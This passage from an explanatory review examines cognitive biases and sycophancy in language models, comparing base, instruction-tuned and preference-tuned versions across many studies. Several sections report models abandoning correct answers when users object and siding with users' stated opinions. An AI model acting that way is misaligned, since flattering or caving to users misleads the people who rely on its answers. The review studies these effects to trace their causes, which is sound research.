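Competence can't explain the first finding, because here the chat models showed weaker effects than the base models. But the chat models weren't more rational, since they reacted to misspellings, which are no better reason to change an opinion than a leading question. They had moved away from the human pattern in both respects. The largest Llama 2 base model came closest to that pattern, but it also reacted to some of the typos and scrambled letters.

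Sharpening can make a model firmer on questions where it leans strongly toward one answer and more erratic where it is nearly undecided. With the exponent of 2.5 from the earlier example, a change of wording that would have moved the probability of one of two options from 90% to 80% moves it only from 99.6% to 97%, while a change that would have moved it from 55% to 45% moves it from 62% to 38%. But Tjuatja and colleagues added the typos to the same questions, so sharpening does not obviously explain why the effect of leading questions would weaken while the effect of typos strengthened.

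The researchers attribute the difference to RLHF, partly because Solar, an instruction-tuned version of the largest Llama 2 model, showed no clear effect. Solar's developers used different instruction data from Meta's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. The surveys also have no right answers and test whether a model can stand in for human respondents. Ignoring leading questions makes a model worse at this, even though it helps with most other tasks.

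These results don't contradict the findings on gambles and logic, because a tuned model can be less sensitive to how a pollster phrases a question and more sensitive to whether a conclusion sounds true. Either study provides little support for the rater-error account, because neither measured whether raters preferred the biased answers.

### What survives on newer models

Tests from 2025 and 2026 mostly leave out base models, so they show only whether a bias persists.

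A more recent test also found success on reflection problems. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model that picks from a list of options and returns probabilities instead of text, so it cannot write out its reasoning. Jev answered nine reflection problems 500 times each and was right every time. Three of the nine were new versions of known items.

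But the same model, Jev, did badly on tests of the conjunction fallacy, which is the error of judging two things together more probable than one of them alone. For example, someone can't be more likely to have a certain job and belong to an activist group than to have the job. Jev chose correctly in all 500 runs of the classic problem and wrongly in all 500 runs of a reworded version, with an average confidence of about 95%. Because repeated runs of one prompt are not separate tests, the researchers wrote 30 more scenarios. Jev committed the fallacy in 54% of its answers to these. It was always right on eleven scenarios and always wrong on nine. A perfect score on a famous problem is evidently a poor guide to performance on similar problems, which is a reason for caution about the reflection results too.

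*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models on real riddles and on plain questions written in the style of riddles, where the straightforward answer is right. All nine did worse on the plain questions. Overall accuracy ranged from 58.5% for DeepSeek V3.1 to 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models looked for a trick that wasn't there, which is the reverse of the bat-and-ball error. The paper suggests that they may be retrieving answers from memory instead of working through each problem. A model trained on enough trick questions would stop falling for tricks but start to see them where there are none, so the disappearance of the bat-and-ball error doesn't necessarily mean better reasoning.

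Belief bias persists in weaker models. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews several studies that found it in syllogisms and other kinds of logical argument. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) tested 14 models on 160 arguments. On average, accuracy was 10.8 percentage points higher on arguments where logic and belief agree than on those where they conflict. The gap was under 2 points in the best models and as much as 46.9 in the weaker ones.

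That measure probably exaggerates the bias, because half the arguments used invented words and the researchers counted all the conclusions of those arguments as unbelievable. A valid argument about blargs and zimons therefore counts as a conflict between logic and belief. A model that judged every argument about real things correctly but called every nonsense argument invalid would get all 82 of the agreeing arguments right and only 40 of the 78 conflicting ones. That is a gap of 49 points with no belief bias. The tiny gaps in the best models are more trustworthy, since they require a model to be about equally accurate on both groups.

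Written reasoning doesn't reliably remove belief bias. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models asked to reason step by step often still gave the believable answer and wrote a logical-sounding justification for it. This result differs from that of the algebra experiment with text-davinci-003, perhaps because an equation leaves less room for plausible wording than a syllogism does.

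The results on choices are harder to compare because the newer tests cover different biases. Jev's answers were nearly immune to framing. In a well-known problem, 72% of people choose the safe option when the outcomes are described as gains, but only 22% do when the same outcomes are described as losses. Jev's share fell only from 100% to 97%, but the probability it gave the risky option rose by 34 percentage points. In a reworded problem, the loss wording lowered that probability by 11 points, the opposite of the human effect. Imperatrice and colleagues point out that such shifts matter when software acts only above a set probability. They also matter for the older studies, because those counted choices, and counting choices can miss a bias in a very confident model, whose top answer may stay the same even when its probabilities change a lot.

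Irrelevant numbers still had some effect. In an earlier experiment, legal professionals gave sentences 2.5 months longer after a dice roll of 9 than after a 3. Jev's estimate rose by 0.3 months.

*Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, published in June 2026, gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same tasks in English, Hebrew and Russian. One was the Wason selection task, in which people have to decide which cards to turn over to test a rule, and tend to overlook the card that could prove it false. The models beat the human control group in every case except ChatGPT in Russian. On questions about word frequency, they still made errors resembling the availability heuristic, which is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. These errors may have a different cause in a language model. If a question depends on the positions of letters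 in words, a model could get it wrong because it reads tokens instead of letters.

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to replicating the Llama 2 study of survey wording, reusing its questions on three models from 2024. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B chose the first option in 77–79% of cases, against 36.8% by chance. People also favor the top of a written list, so this looks human-like. But some of the questions list "Yes" first, so part of the preference may be for agreeing rather than for the position. *CogBias* attributes this group of biases to training methods such as RLHF, but it has no base models for comparison, so its data can't support that.

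## Experiments that trace human-like biases to a stage of training

To find the cause of a bias, researchers have to change one part of training while holding the rest fixed, or examine the judgments the model learned from. These methods can help distinguish biases that a model learns during its initial training on text, biases that raters add, and distortions that people don't share.

### Biases that come with the base model

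Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, trained two base models, OLMo-7B from Ai2 and T5-11B from Google, on both their own usual instruction data and each other's. OLMo's usual data is Tulu-2, a collection of dialogues between users and assistants. T5's is Flan, which gathers more than 1,000 conventional language tasks. If biases come from the tuning data, models trained on the same dataset should have similar biases. If they come from the base model, the two versions of OLMo should have similar biases, and so should the two versions of T5.

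The researchers chose these models because tuning had moved some of their biases in opposite directions. Tuning on Flan raised T5's belief bias on valid arguments, while tuning on Tulu-2 lowered OLMo's from 0.04 to −0.32. T5's certainty effect rose from 0.09 to 0.17, and OLMo's fell from zero to −0.13. These OLMo results are exceptions to the rule in *Instructed to Bias* that instruction tuning amplifies these biases.

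The random seed used in training can also change a model's biases, because it sets the order of the examples and the starting values of newly added weights. Itzhak and colleagues trained each combination with three seeds, making 12 models. Bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than MMLU scores did. Averaged over seeds, the bias scores correlated with those of the original tuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. The researchers describe the original patterns as largely preserved, but a correlation of 0.49 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation. Some of the mismatch may arise because they trained low-rank adapters and used only 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples.

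To compare whole patterns of bias, they gave each model a bias vector, a list of its scores on 32 biases. They then grouped the models by base model or by tuning data and measured the distances between vectors. The silhouette score compares a model's average distance to its own group, $a$, with its average distance to the other group, $b$:

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The score is 1 for perfectly tight, separate groups and about 0 for groups that overlap completely.

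| Grouping | Distance within groups | Distance between groups | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |
| By tuning data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
| At random | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |

Models with the same base were about 11% closer to each other than to models with the other base, compared with about 4% for models with the same tuning data. Only the grouping by base model was significantly better than chance, but both groupings were when the researchers used separate scores for thousands of individual scenarios. Fully tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B made by other developers showed the same ordering.

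The base model was therefore the stronger influence, but a silhouette score of 0.104 is low, and much of the variation between models followed neither grouping. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so the result doesn't show that the biases came from human text. Before tuning, both models scored close to zero on the certainty effect and belief bias. Itzhak and colleagues assume that tuning brought out a latent bias in the base models, which is plausible but hard to distinguish from the competence problem. Their experiment covers only instruction tuning, so it can't show what RLHF or DPO adds.

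Clearer evidence of inheritance comes from a test that base models can take without any tuning. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, put a suggestion before a multiple-choice question, such as "I think the answer is B", and read the probabilities of the answer letters. They attributed the suggestion to the user, a professor, a stranger and others. If $\hat a$ is the model's own answer and $x$ the suggested one, the effect of the suggestion is

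$$\text{push}=\log\frac{p_0(\hat a)}{p_0(x)}-\log\frac{p_s(\hat a)}{p_s(x)},$$

where $p_0$ is the probability without the suggestion and $p_s$ the probability with it. The first term is the lead of the model's own answer. The model can switch to $x$ only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

All four base models gave more weight to a professor's suggestion than to one from a stranger described as nearly always wrong. Across ten such comparisons between suggestions on four question sets, tuned models gave more weight to the same suggestion as their base models in 196 of 200 cases. This is fairly strong evidence that tuned models inherit deference to a claim in the prompt from their base models. Some of this deference is simple priming, though, because the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses no answer, had at least half the effect of the professor's statement.

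Tuning made the leads roughly two to twenty times larger, which can make a model look less suggestible than it is. Suppose a model gives its own answer 60% and the suggested one 20%, a lead of $\ln 3\approx 1.1$. Sharpening with the exponent of 2.5 from the earlier example raises the lead to about 2.7. A suggestion that cuts both leads by 2 would change the original model's answer but not the sharpened model's.

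### What raters prefer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for evidence that raters add a bias by examining their choices in Anthropic's human preference data. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies using 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model using only these features predicted the raters' choices with 71.3% accuracy. With the other features held constant, agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors. But no feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favored truthful replies.

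The researchers also collected 266 misconceptions and showed crowd workers two replies to each, one agreeing persuasively with the mistake and one explaining why it was wrong. The workers usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. They couldn't look anything up, and they didn't hold the misconceptions themselves as users would, so their mistakes show that a persuasive falsehood can fool raters but don't show that raters enjoy being agreed with.

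The preference model behind Claude 2 was less reliable, scoring the agreeing reply above a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time. Its higher scores for explained corrections suggest that it was partly rewarding detail and polish, which the bare corrections lacked.

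Optimizing against this preference model had mixed effects. When Sharma and colleagues sampled up to 32 replies and kept the one with the highest score, the model was less likely to change its answers to suit the user or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat the poem mistakes and to praise a text more when the user liked it. Sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

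One weakness of the evidence from preference data is that agreeing with a user is often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated valid claims from invalid ones in three sets of human judgments. HH-RLHF is the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues used, Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of a public website, and Community Alignment surveys people in five countries. The table gives the share of comparisons in which raters chose the more agreeable reply minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

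| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Only Chatbot Arena shows a strong preference for agreement with the invalid claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple account that raters teach models to flatter. The difference between datasets also suggests that a developer can reduce flattery by changing who the raters are and what they see.

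A weak preference can have a large effect after tuning. In HH-RLHF, raters chose the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. Excluding ties, this is a reward difference of $\ln(35.5/24.9)\approx 0.35$ under the Bradley–Terry assumption. If agreeableness alone accounted for this difference, a model that agreed half the time before tuning would agree 67% of the time at $\beta=0.5$ and 97% at $\beta=0.1$. The calculation applies the same reward difference to valid and invalid claims, but a model that can tell them apart might learn to agree mainly when the user is right.

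Developers build reward models from language models, so some of a reward model's leanings come from the language model rather than from raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models based on Llama favored words about what psychologists call agency (individual achievement), while those based on Gemma favored words about communion (connection with others). The gap shrank with more preference data, but a reward model built on a third base, Qwen, still differed from the other two after training on 100,000 preferences.

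### Training on deliberately biased judgments

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) used simulated judgments to test whether a model would learn a reasoning bias if its raters had one. They used a benchmark of 30,000 choice problems that also supplied most of the biases in the data-swapping experiment. From each problem they took the least biased option and the most biased one, and labeled the most biased one as preferred three times out of four. They trained a reward model on these labels and used reinforcement learning to tune Mistral 7B against it.

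Before training, Mistral gave the least biased answer 42.4% of the time. After ordinary RLHF on the biased labels, it did so 1.8% of the time, even though a quarter of the labels favored that answer. With evenly split labels, the figure was 47.9%. Training therefore exaggerated the majority's bias, as the formula for the RLHF optimum predicts for raters who share an error.

The proposed correction reduces the influence of suspect judgments. Another language model estimates the probability $D$ that a choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the pair gets the weight

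$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta-D)}},$$

where $\theta$ is the threshold at which the weight falls to one half and $k$ sets how sharply it falls. The reward model then predicts the rater's choice from $w$ times the difference in reward. A pair with a weight near zero has almost no effect on what it learns.

With this correction, the share of least biased answers rose to 67.6%. The improvement depended on how well the judge recognized the bias. For the 21 types of bias the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, the corrected model beat ordinary RLHF by more than 80 percentage points. For the four types where its accuracy was below 55%, the gain was at most one point. The method also needed a small set of problems with known answers to adjust the judge and choose $k$ and $\theta$.

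Horter and colleagues show convincingly that models pick up bias from the labels they are trained on. They assume that human raters supply biased labels but don't test this, because no person made any of the judgments in the experiment.

Consistent labels can also override a model's original leanings. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models to favor one side of six cultural-value scales, such as individualism against collectivism. The models came to choose the trained side by default, even when they had originally leaned the other way and even on questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of training. Instruction tuning, DPO and RLHF all had this effect. The models also became worse at recognizing which answer matched the opposite side.

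Neither end of these scales is an error, so the experiment doesn't test cognitive bias directly. But it does limit how far the finding that biases follow the base model generalizes. Tulu-2 and Flan are general-purpose datasets that weren't designed to increase or reduce belief bias, so the base model's tendencies could still appear. Labels that all favor one direction can have a much larger effect.

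### Preference tuning without human raters

Open models let researchers check whether real preference tuning makes sycophancy worse. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three models at each stage of training. The pushback test measures how often a model abandons a correct mathematical or medical answer when the user objects. The opinion test measures how often it sides with the user's stated view, where 50% means it leans neither way. The social test checks whether the model validates the user's feelings or conduct, avoids direct advice and accepts the user's framing.

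| Test | Model | Base | Instruction tuning | Preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
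| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference tuning raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, but the average change across all nine was only +0.3 points. Social sycophancy rose by 27 to 35 points between the base model and the end of instruction tuning, although SmolLM3 also went through another training stage in between. The largest increase after instruction tuning was 11.7 points on OLMo 3's opinion test, which occurred during RLVR.

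The paper's title overstates these results. AI models, not people, supplied the preferences for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Much of the instruction data also came from AI models that had already been through preference tuning, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, so these models may have picked up earlier raters' preferences by imitation. Some scores also had little room to rise. In the formula from Shapira and colleagues, the change in a behavior is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is how often the model shows the behavior. This product is 0.25 at 50% but only 0.075 at SmolLM3's 91.8%.

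The base models' high scores on the pushback test are also doubtful. Yao and colleagues found that base models mostly kept a correct answer when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", while every tuned model gave in more often than its base at the same level of confidence. Yang and colleagues used longer written answers and a series of stronger objections, some with invented reasons or citations, which may explain the difference. Yao and colleagues also found that Tülu 3 gave in most often after instruction tuning and less often after DPO, while OLMo 2 gave in more often after each stage.

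Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger effect of DPO in OLMo 3. They took 1,000 exam questions that every model in the study had answered correctly and challenged each answer with 11 objections. The instruction-tuned model gave in 12% of the time and the DPO model 32%.

The researchers traced most of the increase to one part of the DPO data, in which a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote all the preferred replies and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote all the rejected ones. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels to prefer the small model's replies, the rate fell to 0.6%. Both runs used the same prompts and replies, which is strong evidence that the labels caused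 the difference.

The preference pairs contained almost no sycophancy. In the full dataset, about 6% of both preferred and rejected replies agreed with a view the user had expressed. When only one reply in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred reply 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible for the model's sycophancy didn't reduce it.

The DPO objective offers an explanation. If model $C$ writes every preferred reply and model $R$ every rejected one, the reward that best fits the labels is

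$$r(y)=\ln\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}.$$

Training rewards anything that $C$ does more often than $R$, so the trained model can learn a difference in habits that no single pair shows. Instruction tuning on the preferred replies alone produced less than half the increase, which fits this explanation. Blank and colleagues found that DPO slightly reduced giving in for Tülu 3, where an AI judge chose among replies from many models.

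Preference tuning can therefore make a model sycophantic even if no rater prefers agreement. The evidence that human raters add sycophancy is weaker. Raters have shown a mild preference for agreement and can fall for persuasive errors, but no experiment here traces a bias from real human judgments through a reward model to a language model while holding everything else constant. For errors such as belief bias and the certainty effect, no one has even measured the raters' preferences.

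### Distortions people do not share

Reward models' preferences differ from those of the people they are supposed to imitate. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* reports that preference models chose the more structured reply 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1% of the time. When one reply was vaguer or had more jargon, their choice differed from the human majority's in more than half of cases. The evidence for this mismatch is good because people judged the same replies, but it is less clear how much of the mismatch carries over to finished assistants.

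In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) used moral dilemmas and found omission bias in both people and language models, but more strongly in the models. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal or greater harm from doing nothing. Most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, a yes–no bias that people didn't show. Such a model may reject an action when asked whether to take it, then reject avoiding it when asked whether to refrain.

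Cheung and colleagues also compared models with and without fine-tuning and concluded that both biases probably arise when developers tune models for use as chatbots. This comparison is better evidence of the biases' origin than tests of released models alone. But they didn't separate the stages of tuning, so the comparison doesn't show whether training on example answers or on preferences caused the biases. The same limit applies to the finding that Llama 2 chat models overreacted to typos in survey questions. Testing separate instruction-tuned and preference-tuned versions on the same dilemmas, with each question worded both ways, would show which stage introduces the preference for "no".
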